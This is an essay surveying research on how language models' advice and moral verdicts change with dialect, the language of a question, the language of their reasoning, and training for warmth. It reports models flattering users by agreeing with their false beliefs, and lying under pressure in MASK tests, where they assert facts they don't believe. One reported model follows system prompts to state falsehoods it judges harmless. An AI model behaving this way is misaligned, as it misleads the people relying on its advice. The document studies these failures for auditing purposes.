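A user's dialect can affect a model's judgment even when she says nothing about her feelings or circumstances. Researchers have long studied this effect in people with the *matched-guise* technique, which presents the same content in two varieties of a language and compares how people judge the speaker. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models by measuring how strongly the models associated various adjectives with sentences in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and with their Standard American English equivalents.

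The models associated African American Vernacular English with more negative traits, but they described African Americans more favourably when the prompt stated the speaker's race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' responses to the dialect and to the stated race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this gap was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor who had only asked those models about African Americans could have missed the prejudice.

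Abdullah and Orji extended the experiment to ten open-weight models and added two Nigerian varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They presented 260 statements in all four varieties and asked the models to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Overall, the models used more negative adjectives for speakers of AAVE and Pidgin than for speakers of Standard American English. For tenants, negative adjectives were about 20% more likely after Pidgin. The models used fewer negative adjectives for Nigerian Standard English than for the American standard, so bias against Nigerians can't explain the whole pattern.

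The effects were small, only modestly larger than the differences from comparing a person who likes red with one who likes blue. The evidence for prejudice is also weaker for Pidgin than for AAVE, because Pidgin made many positive adjectives more likely too. It made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for roommates, and it raised "reliable" more than "unreliable" for tenants. The effects may partly be due to unfamiliar text, since Pidgin was much harder for the models to predict than either standard variety.

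These experiments measure what a model associates with a speaker, which could differ from the advice it gives her. To test whether those associations affect its advice, an auditor could have the dog-food seller describe her $60 cost and $40 profit in AAVE and in Standard American English, then compare the model's verdicts on her plan. Grading the replies one at a time would be safer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models show more bias when they compare texts directly, and a model grader might do the same.

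### More recent models

Larger models usually gave steadier answers in these experiments, which might suggest that sensitivity to wording is disappearing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) offers some support. It gave four models 262 dilemmas in two wordings, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. However, this result is an average over all the dilemmas, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and the paper claims robustness only to the rewrites it tested.

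Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked at individual cases and found much larger effects. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their study comes closest to repeating van Nuenen and Sachdeva's on newer models, though none of the nine was among the strongest of late 2026.

Each model played an agent that had to choose between two defensible actions. In one scenario, it detected a chemical leak but had instructions to wait for legal review. In another, it had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asked about its data policy, and the agent could either answer directly or send a link, which its employer preferred. The researchers wrote five full paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness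 and ran each version 100 times.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action in nearly every run under one wording and in almost none under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. The difference reached 97 points for GPT-5.4 and exceeded 50 in at least one scenario for eight of the nine models. Even if a model were evenly split, chance would typically produce a spread of only about 12 points among five wordings. However, these are each model's worst results from three scenarios that the researchers designed to be difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly stable on the chemical leak but did badly on the data policy, so a good result in one scenario was a poor predictor of the result in another.

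Libert and colleagues also included a positive control by adding facts that made one action clearly better. On the data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered the customer directly in almost every run, whatever the wording. It often still did so even when told that its internal documents contained errors and that the customer preferred the link. It chose the better action in only about 71% of the control runs. GPT-5.4 was unstable on the original scenario but chose correctly in every control run. An auditor who tested only for stability would have preferred Claude.

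Results can also depend on how the question is reworded. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reversed moral questions in two ways, by changing the verb and by recasting the whole question. On two Claude models, a leaning caused by the question's wording was smaller when only the verb changed. On a third model, Luna, one of the main effects appeared under one method but not the other. Luna also gave the same answer to an identical prompt only 85.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

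Developers can train a model to be more consistent under one kind of rewording, but the improvement may not extend to others. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on its own moral arguments changed its verdict less often when the answer options were swapped (6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%), but it accepted the user's framing of a situation more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the changed verdicts to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29%.

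## Experiments that translate the question

A model that judges a plan the same way in casual and formal English might still judge it differently in Hindi. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two possibilities. The model could be a polyglot, with one set of opinions that it expresses in every language, or a multitude, in effect a collection of monolingual models with different opinions. If it is a multitude, a developer would have to correct an opinion separately in each language, whereas a single correction might be enough for a polyglot.

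### One set of answers or many

Labat and colleagues used 24 questions from the European Values Study, a survey that exists in human translations. They used the Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish versions. They asked each question with its five answer options in all 120 possible orders, with two kinds of option label and three ways of ending the prompt, which makes 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. More than thirty open models answered ten of the questions, and the seven most consistent models also answered the other fourteen.

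Even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer to only 59.27% of the versions on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its score rose to 77.38% when the researchers merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree. These scores combine the effects of every change to the prompt, so they don't show how much of the inconsistency came from language.

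To find that out, the researchers calculated the *mutual information* between the language and the answer, which is the drop in entropy once the language is known:

mutual information = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer, given the language)

Suppose a model is asked about a statement in eight languages, and it agrees half the time and disagrees the other half, so the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. If it always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, knowing the language removes the whole bit, and the model is a multitude on that question. The model is merely inconsistent if its answers are evenly split within every language, because knowing the language then doesn't reduce the entropy.

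With three answer categories, Llama's average entropy was 0.84 bits, and knowing the language reduced it by 0.187 bits, a little over a fifth. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was almost as consistent overall, but language accounted for nearly a third of its uncertainty. Knowing the order of the options reduced uncertainty about as much as knowing the language did. However, there were 120 orders and eight languages, and a factor with more values can look informative by chance. After Labat and colleagues adjusted for this, language was the most informative factor for all seven models.

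The effect of language depended heavily on the question. In all eight languages, all seven models most often rejected the idea that men should have priority for jobs. They also agreed that same-sex couples make equally good parents in all but one of the 56 combinations of model and language. But when asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama mostly agreed in two languages, disagreed in three and was neutral in three. The four questions with the largest language effects all concerned work or family obligations.

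One possible explanation, which Labat and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that fine-tuning against harmful answers gave the models the same views on discrimination in every language, but left their views on work and family to the training text. Whatever the cause, an auditor who asked only about discrimination would have found consistent answers across languages, while one who asked only about work would have found answers that varied more. The study used models from 2024, one translation per language and no paraphrases. It also took each answer from the probability of the option label, a method that has proved fragile in other studies.

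### Different verdicts, similar arguments

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whether changing the language of a moral case changes a model's verdict, its reasons or both. They had 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters reason step by step about cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They compared the models' verdicts with people's, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

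UniMoral, one of the study's four collections of cases, contains dilemmas that people judged separately in each language, so the researchers didn't have to translate anything. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, a gap that mistranslation can't explain.

Either different values or a weaker command of Hindi might explain it. If the models took on the morals of each language's community, they should do best on Chinese cases when judging in Chinese. On a collection with Chinese origins and Chinese annotators, they instead did best in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Together with the lead for English elsewhere, this looks more like uneven competence than six sets of values. An auditor should therefore check comprehension in every language before comparing verdicts. For the dog-food plan,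 the auditor could ask the model how much each customer costs to win and how much profit each one brings in.

Farid and colleagues then examined the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the highest average score. Another model labelled the ethical theories in them. Arguments from consequences were the most common in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the total weight, while arguments from duty were the most common in Hindi. The explanations also went through similar stages in every language. The researchers conclude that the models' reasoning is much more alike across languages than their verdicts.

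That conclusion comes from comparing verdicts from 13 models with explanations from one. The labels are also coarse. Two explanations can both be labeled as being about consequences but support opposite verdicts, because one emphasizes the founder's savings and the other her hopes. An expert checked the labels on only 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi.

The researchers had little success finding stable values behind the verdicts. In the translated cases, wording that suggested care for others made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in four of the six languages. In UniMoral, people's questionnaire answers about how much they valued care didn't predict the models' choices in any language. The two measures differ, so the results don't strictly conflict, but neither identifies a commitment that an auditor could use to predict verdicts in new cases.

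### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (January 2026), Li, Kang and De Bie separated the effect of the question's language from the effect of the language the model reasons in. They used 847 disputes from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection, and prepared each one in English and Chinese. They asked nine models whether the narrator had behaved badly and told them which of the two languages to reason in, which gave four combinations of question language and reasoning language.

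In one dispute, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. To find out which change of language matters more, the researchers calculated each effect as an average:

effect of reasoning language = average, over both story languages, of |blame rate with Chinese reasoning − blame rate with English reasoning|

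The effect of story language is calculated the same way, with the roles of the two languages reversed. Changing the reasoning language moved the blame rate by 7.16 percentage points on the Reddit disputes and 6.88 on the Chinese ones, while changing the story language moved it by 3.46 and 3.34 points. The effects varied widely across models. Ernie 4.5's blame rate shifted by more than 20 points when the reasoning language changed, but Claude Sonnet 4's moved by less than 3 points when either language changed. On average, models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

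Li and colleagues conclude that the language of the written reasoning matters about twice as much as the language of the story. That is true of the average blame rate but not of individual verdicts. On the Reddit disputes, changing either language flipped a similar number of verdicts. On the Chinese disputes, four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, changed their verdicts clearly more often when the story's language changed than when the reasoning language did. The flips caused by translating the story must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out in the average, while those caused by changing the reasoning language went mostly in one direction.

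The researchers also ran each case only once, at temperature zero, so they had no estimate of random flips to subtract from the flip rates. Random flips would add about equally to both counts and make the two changes look more alike than they are. They would affect the average blame rates less, because they tend to cancel out over hundreds of cases.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models weighed moral concerns differently in the two languages. They scored how far each story involved concerns such as harm, equality, loyalty and authority, and fitted a formula to predict each model's verdicts from these scores. The concerns' order of importance barely changed between conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models' general tendency to assign blame changed more. The researchers call this calibration drift and think developers could correct it more easily than value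 drift.

For the dog-food seller, calibration drift could mean that a model weighs her losses the same way in both languages but needs a larger loss in Chinese before it advises her to wait. If she loses $20 per customer, she might get the same advice in both. If she loses $2, the advice might differ, which would matter to her even though the model's priorities were the same.

It is less clear that the reasoning language itself caused the shift. The instruction told models, for example, that they were native Chinese speakers who thought only in Chinese, so it assigned an identity as well as a language. When the researchers asked for Chinese answers that applied English moral standards, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also about four times shorter, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Some models didn't follow the instruction to reason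 in English about Chinese stories. Among those that mostly did, the difference on the Chinese disputes fell from twofold to 1.62-fold.

Separate evidence suggests that identity matters. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey items to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective. Naming the culture brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than switching to its language did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the culture in English. A cleaner version of Li and colleagues' experiment would tell the model only to write its reasoning in Chinese.

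### Answers about governments

The strongest evidence that translation can change what a model asserts comes from questions about China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six studies published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers and rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On prompts that weren't about China, their choices were no different from chance.

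This control rules out the simple explanation that GPT-3.5 is just more courteous in Chinese. If it were, its Chinese answers should have sounded more favourable about other subjects too.

The researchers also used model graders. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that these graders preferred the Chinese answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. However, Claude Opus graded the Claude models, so the highest figure comes from a model comparing its own answers. The graders' figure for GPT-3.5 is close to the annotators', which is somewhat reassuring.

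"More favourable" can mean anything from a kinder adjective to a different claim. In another of the six studies, the claim changed. The researchers gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on Chinese state-scripted news and asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that before the extra training, the model answered that China is an autocratic country whose power is concentrated in the central government. Afterwards, it answered that China is not autocratic and is a democratic country.

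These answers differ in substance by Frege's test, since a country can't be an autocracy and not be one. They would also leave a reader with different beliefs about who holds power in China. Politeness in Chinese doesn't require a speaker to turn one answer into the other. But the ratings of the commercial models don't show how many of their answers differed this starkly. To find out, an auditor would have to check whether each pair differed in wording, strength or verdict.

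Waight and colleagues used the extra training to test whether state media could cause the gap, because outsiders can't inspect or change the training data of GPT or Claude. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The commercial models could also complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests they had seen such text in training.

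After training on as few as 6,400 state-scripted articles, Llama gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. General state media had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect still. This suggests that the content of the articles mattered, not just the extra training in Chinese.

The training also made Llama's answers more favourable in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. This result doesn't fit either of Labat and colleagues' hypotheses neatly, because a pure multitude would have changed only in Chinese and a pure polyglot would have changed equally in every language.

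The experiment shows that state media can produce such a gap, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap in commercial models is due to state media. According to Good Authority, a model is more likely to be influenced by recently added documents, so the same articles might have had less effect if they had been mixed into the original training text.

The final study went beyond China to cover 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. For countries with the freest press, there was little difference. This is only a correlation, and languages also differ in how much text they have online and how well models handle them. But poor language skills alone don't obviously explain why the errors favour governments.

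The commercial models in the original audits are all old now, but the researchers have repeated the audits on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on their companion site, tests nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 828 prompts about six countries. All nine still answered more favourably about China in Chinese. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship with press freedom, using about 135 prompts per country.

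DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap between the two languages, because its English answers were already very favourable to China. They described the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the Chinese Communist Party's own term. An invariance test would count the small gap in the model's favour. Such a test can show that a model takes the same position in two languages, but not that the position is accurate or independent.

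The newer audits also leave out every prompt that a model refused in either language, which was 22.5% of prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original study kept refusals, which usually lost the comparison. Leaving them out makes the remaining comparisons fairer, but a model that answers a question in English and refuses it in Chinese gives its users different content, so an auditor should count such cases separately.

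Some political differences don't depend on the language of the prompt. Osmonbekov describes a test in which Meta's Oversight Board sent ten models requests for political criticism that differed only in the country. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. A translation test would not detect this difference if the model behaved the same way in every language.

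### Ratings and personality tests

An informal test in March 2026 covered a wider range of topics. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) scored each topic from 0 to 100 for its importance and benefit to society, 20 times in each of four languages. With Arabic prompts, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion. Their scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable. With Hindi prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times.

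Four languages and a short list of topics can't establish that a model has a separate value system in Arabic. The question also combines how important a topic is with how positive it is, and a translation might shift the emphasis from one to the other. But a general tendency to give higher or lower numbers in Arabic can't explain the pattern, because some scores rose while others fell. The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the problem disappears as models grow.

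Psychological questionnaires show similar shifts. *AIPsychoBench* subtracts a model's English scores from its scores in another language and divides by the maximum score. In Arabic, items about basing one's self-worth on God's love scored 20.2% higher on average than in English, and interest in religious activities scored 6.7% higher. A model may be answering as a typical writer of Arabic would, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would advise someone in Arabic.

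Differences in scoring can also look like differences in personality. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, a model played 829 people who took the same personality test in several languages. Its average extraversion score was 2.26 in English and 3.25 in Turkish. The test also has a lie scale, which is meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. The Spanish scores on this scale are inverted, according to a note in the paper, so the model's averages of 5.89 in English and 0.61 in Spanish can't be compared directly.

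Scores can change even when the language stays the same. *Personality testing of large language models* (Royal Society Open Science, 2024) found limited stability over time. If an auditor ran the English questionnaire in March and the Arabic one in June, a change over time could be mistaken for an effect of language. Alternating the languages within each session would prevent this.

Language can affect what a model's answers emphasize as well as how it scores things. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in Nature Human Behaviour that found responses were more relationship-focused and context-aware in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical in English. A founder might hear more about her family in one language and more about her margins in the other. Both answers could be good advice, as long as both include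 the loss.

### How people answer in another language

People's moral judgments can also change with the language of the question. In 2014, the psychologist Albert Costa and colleagues reported that people who considered a moral dilemma in a foreign language were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram. They argued that a foreign language provokes a weaker emotional reaction, so the thought of pushing someone influences the decision less. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2015, 2017 and 2022 that also found shifts in moral judgment, which they describe as generally more lenient.

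The models in their own experiment also became more lenient in Chinese, but the resemblance may be superficial. The human effect depends on which language is foreign to the person. Models learn all their languages from text, usually with far more English than any other language. If unfamiliarity made them lenient, they should be more lenient in Hindi and Arabic too, and most lenient in the languages they were trained on least. Li and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, so they can't tell whether the cause is Chinese in particular or any language other than English. Costa's explanation also relies on emotional reactions, which have no obvious counterpart in a model.

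Survey researchers have found a different effect in people fluent in both languages. *Implicit bias in digital health* explains that the language of an interview can bring a different cultural framework to mind and change their answers. This is closer to what a model might do when Arabic prompts raise its scores for religion, because the training text in each language also carries cultural associations.

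These comparisons suggest that some variation between languages is normal for anyone who speaks several, but that doesn't make it acceptable in an adviser. A bilingual accountant who told Hindi-speaking clients to launch a losing business and Russian-speaking clients to wait couldn't justify it by saying that bilingual people often change their answers. The comparison with people is more useful for questions on which a reasonable person might be undecided, such as whether work should come before leisure.

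### Whether the translation asks the same question

Bad translation could explain any of these differences, but the studies guard against it in different ways. Labat and colleagues used survey questions translated by people, and part of Farid and colleagues' evidence needed no translation. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with Google Translate in place of a language model, and the reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the story language. Waight and colleagues had graders compare the answers in both English and Chinese translation. Mistranslation is unlikely to explain all the results, although it could still explain the result on any one question.

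Even an accurate translation can change how formal a text is. Li and colleagues point out that their Reddit disputes are in casual English, while the Chinese cases began as formal editorial prose. A translator who turns Reddit slang into standard Chinese changes both the language and the formality. An auditor could separate the two by commissioning a casual and a formal translation of every question.

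Translating a single word can subtly change a question's meaning. Several items in the European Values Study concern duties, such as whether work is a duty towards society. The German version uses *Pflicht*, which also appears in the German words for compulsory schooling and military conscription. The usual Russian word for duty, *dolg*, also means a debt. A model that agrees in English and disagrees in German might hold different views of work in the two languages, or it might be rejecting a hint of compulsion that the English word lacks. An auditor only needs a translation close enough to predict the model's advice, even if, as Quine argued, no amount of evidence could identify a single correct one.

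Labat and colleagues' results suggest that the word "duty" isn't the main reason answers vary by language. Knowing the language removed 0.43 bits of uncertainty about answers on whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and 0.38 bits on whether having children is a duty to society, both well above the average of about 0.25. But the item describing work as a duty was no more sensitive to language than average. The most sensitive item, at 0.56 bits, was about whether people need a job to develop their talents, which doesn't concern duty.

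A concrete case would be a better test than another questionnaire. An auditor could describe a woman whose father needs daily care and who has been offered a good job in another city, and ask in each language what she should do. The description doesn't need the word "duty". If the model gives the same advice in German and Russian, its different answers to the survey probably came from the word. If its advice differs more between the two languages than between two independent translations into German, the auditor has much better evidence that the model's judgment depends on the language.

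## Experiments that change the model's own manner

An auditor can also keep the question the same and change the model's manner. Developers do this whenever they train a model to be friendlier or give it a system prompt that describes a cheerful shop assistant. If manner and commitments are separate, the friendlier model should still tell the dog-food seller that she will lose $20 on every customer.

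### Training a model to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o) to sound warmer. For training data, they took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, validating language and informality, while keeping exactly the same meaning and facts. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models came across as warmer.

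The original and warmth-trained versions of each model answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. They wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, smaller than the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract.

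In a summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example of what went wrong. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". The two answers differ in content, and someone having a heart attack could act on the second.

The gap depended on what else the user wrote. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness, warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user deferred to the model, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Warm models also agreed with more of users' mistakes, making 11 points more errors than the originals when users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. An auditor should therefore worry most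 about users like a founder who is sad and believes her plan will make money.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also did about as well on a maths test and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

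The most important check was a "cold" control, in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. In 79% of the test conditions, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones.

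The researchers also used system prompts, instead of fine-tuning, to instruct the models to be warm. Accuracy often fell, though by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, came when users stated a wrong belief.

All of this depends on the warm rewrites having kept the original content, and the researchers checked only 50 of them against the originals. The rewrites also included "validating language", and validating someone's feelings can easily become validating what they said. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while rewriting, the models learned from softer corrections as well as a softer tone.

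### The same training without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning caused most of the decline and would have caused it whatever the tone. For *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they rebuilt the dataset from the same source with 15,870 conversations, almost ten times as many as the original. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, another made every reply warm, and an "adaptive" version matched the tone to the subject. They trained three small models on these versions, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, each with about 8 billion parameters.

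The table shows the models' average drop, in percentage points, on the three tests both teams used. The figures for Shi and colleagues are averages of the scores they report for their three models.

| Test | Shi and colleagues, original replies | Shi and colleagues, warm replies | Ibrahim and colleagues, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 7.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
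| Medicine (MedQA) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 8.6 |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues also tested maths, logic, coding, safety and other skills. Excluding the empathy test, the warm model beat the one trained on the original replies in 16 of 30 comparisons and lost in 11. The DeepSeek model did worst when trained on the original replies, losing 27 points on maths, compared with 23 when trained on the warm ones.

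Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and testing. The training conversations are long and cover many subjects, while most of the tests use short questions with one right answer, so training on the conversations may make a model worse at the tests. To check this, they made a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Llama's maths score fell by only 1 point after warm training on this dataset, compared with 14 points after training on the original ShareGPT replies.

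This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. The smaller dataset gave the models less training, and GPT-4o wrote its replies from scratch. Many of the questions also came from the training portions of the benchmarks' own datasets, so it is unsurprising that the models kept the skills those benchmarks test. This time there was also no version with a neutral tone.

### What each control rules out

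The cold control shows that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that a model trained on GPT-4's rewrites may pick up GPT-4's values along with the warmth. The cold control partly answers this objection, because the cold replies were also rewrites and training on them did little harm.

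But the cold replies were also direct and concise, which may help with factual questions. If the conversations lowered a model's score by 7 points and directness raised it by 7, the cold model would look unharmed, and anyone comparing the warm model with it would attribute the conversations' damage to warmth. The team also didn't run the control on the two smaller models. For GPT-4o, which the team could only train through OpenAI's service, they had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version, so the warm and cold versions weren't trained in quite the same way.

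The control with original replies shows that small models can lose this much accuracy without any warmth. But those replies were older ChatGPT answers and may have been worse than the rewrites. If the rewriting fixed errors or made the replies clearer, that could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

The two teams also tested the models differently. Ibrahim and colleagues found their losses in free-text answers, and most of their warm models did as well as before on multiple-choice questions. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for both misconceptions and medicine. They may therefore have measured a general loss of skill in small models, and missed a tendency that appears only when a model has to tell someone they are wrong. One of their three models was Llama 8B, the only model whose knowledge clearly suffered in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

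The sycophancy test had little room to show harm because, before any training, the three models already gave the answer that would please the user more than 93% of the time. Another test used emotional messages, but it did not include the models trained on ShareGPT conversations. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six models tested. The untrained Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent distressed users to crisis services without answering their medical question.

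When a system prompt alone changes the tone, training can't explain the effects. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the Oxford team's instructions to be warm, and its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The same instructions raised Llama 8B's maths score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score. Shi and colleagues suspect that the detailed prompt helped Llama organise its working. Testing a neutral prompt of the same length would show how much of each change was due to warmth.

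One experiment could decide most of this. The same model would rewrite every reply three times: once warmly, once coldly, and once in different words with the tone unchanged. The researchers would train small and large models on each set, repeat the training several times, and calculate:

effect of training = errors after neutral training − errors before training

effect of warmth = errors after warm training − errors after neutral training

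If Shi and colleagues are right, most of the loss will come from training. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, warmth will have a large effect, especially in free-text answers to sad users with mistaken beliefs. Training on a fourth set of replies, in which warm answers plainly correct the user, would show whether the warm tone itself does harm or whether models learn to agree because warmth and agreement so often occur together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest such training as a possible remedy.

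Training a model to express values other than warmth may also have side effects. Arora and colleagues trained versions of three open models to each express one of 15 values, such as honesty, creativity or privacy, using existing pairs of replies in which only one expressed the value. Training on every value made the models' language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic. But another model identified the values from the text, and human annotators confirmed only 38% of its labels for empathy. Labels based on text can show that a model talks as if it were honest or empathetic, which is weaker evidence than a test of what it does.

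### Comparing a statement with a belief

A warm model that endorses a false claim may no longer know the truth, or it may know it and not say so. An auditor can tell these apart with a method called MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). Its roughly 1,500 examples each concern a fact that can be checked, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The method has three steps:

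1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. In some cases, a system prompt supplies the facts privately and encourages the model to tell the user something else.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief.
3. A model grader works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

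A model that asserts something it doesn't believe here counts as lying. The belief's accuracy is scored separately, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest.

An auditor could change the model's manner instead of applying pressure. For the dog-food plan, the auditor would ask the model neutrally what the seller makes or loses on each customer, then have it answer the same question while consoling the seller, and compare the two answers.

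| Neutral answer | Answer while consoling her | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She loses $20 | She loses $20 | Only the manner changed |
| She loses $20 | She makes money | The model is telling her something it doesn't believe |
| She makes money | She makes money | The model has misunderstood the figures, or training has changed its belief |
| Varies from one attempt to the next | Either | The model has no stable belief to compare |

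An auditor who fine-tunes a model to be warmer should also ask the original model the neutral question. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether a wrong belief came from the training.

Shi and colleagues included 125 MASK questions in their tests, and the results are less favorable to warmth than the paper's title suggests. After warm training on the dataset that resembled the tests, the honesty score fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek, although most of the models' other scores barely changed. With so few questions, Qwen's drop could be chance, but Llama's almost certainly isn't. The adaptive versions scored higher on honesty than the warm ones for all three models. The drops look more like a change in what the models would say than a loss of knowledge, but without a neutral version for comparison, they don't prove that warmth was responsible.

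Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025 and found that lying was common. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. When the researchers later took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answer matched the MASK label 83.6% of the time.

Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of one of Anthropic's reports, gives honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the claim to be fairly harmless. A consoling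 model might also judge a reassuring remark to a founder to be fairly harmless.

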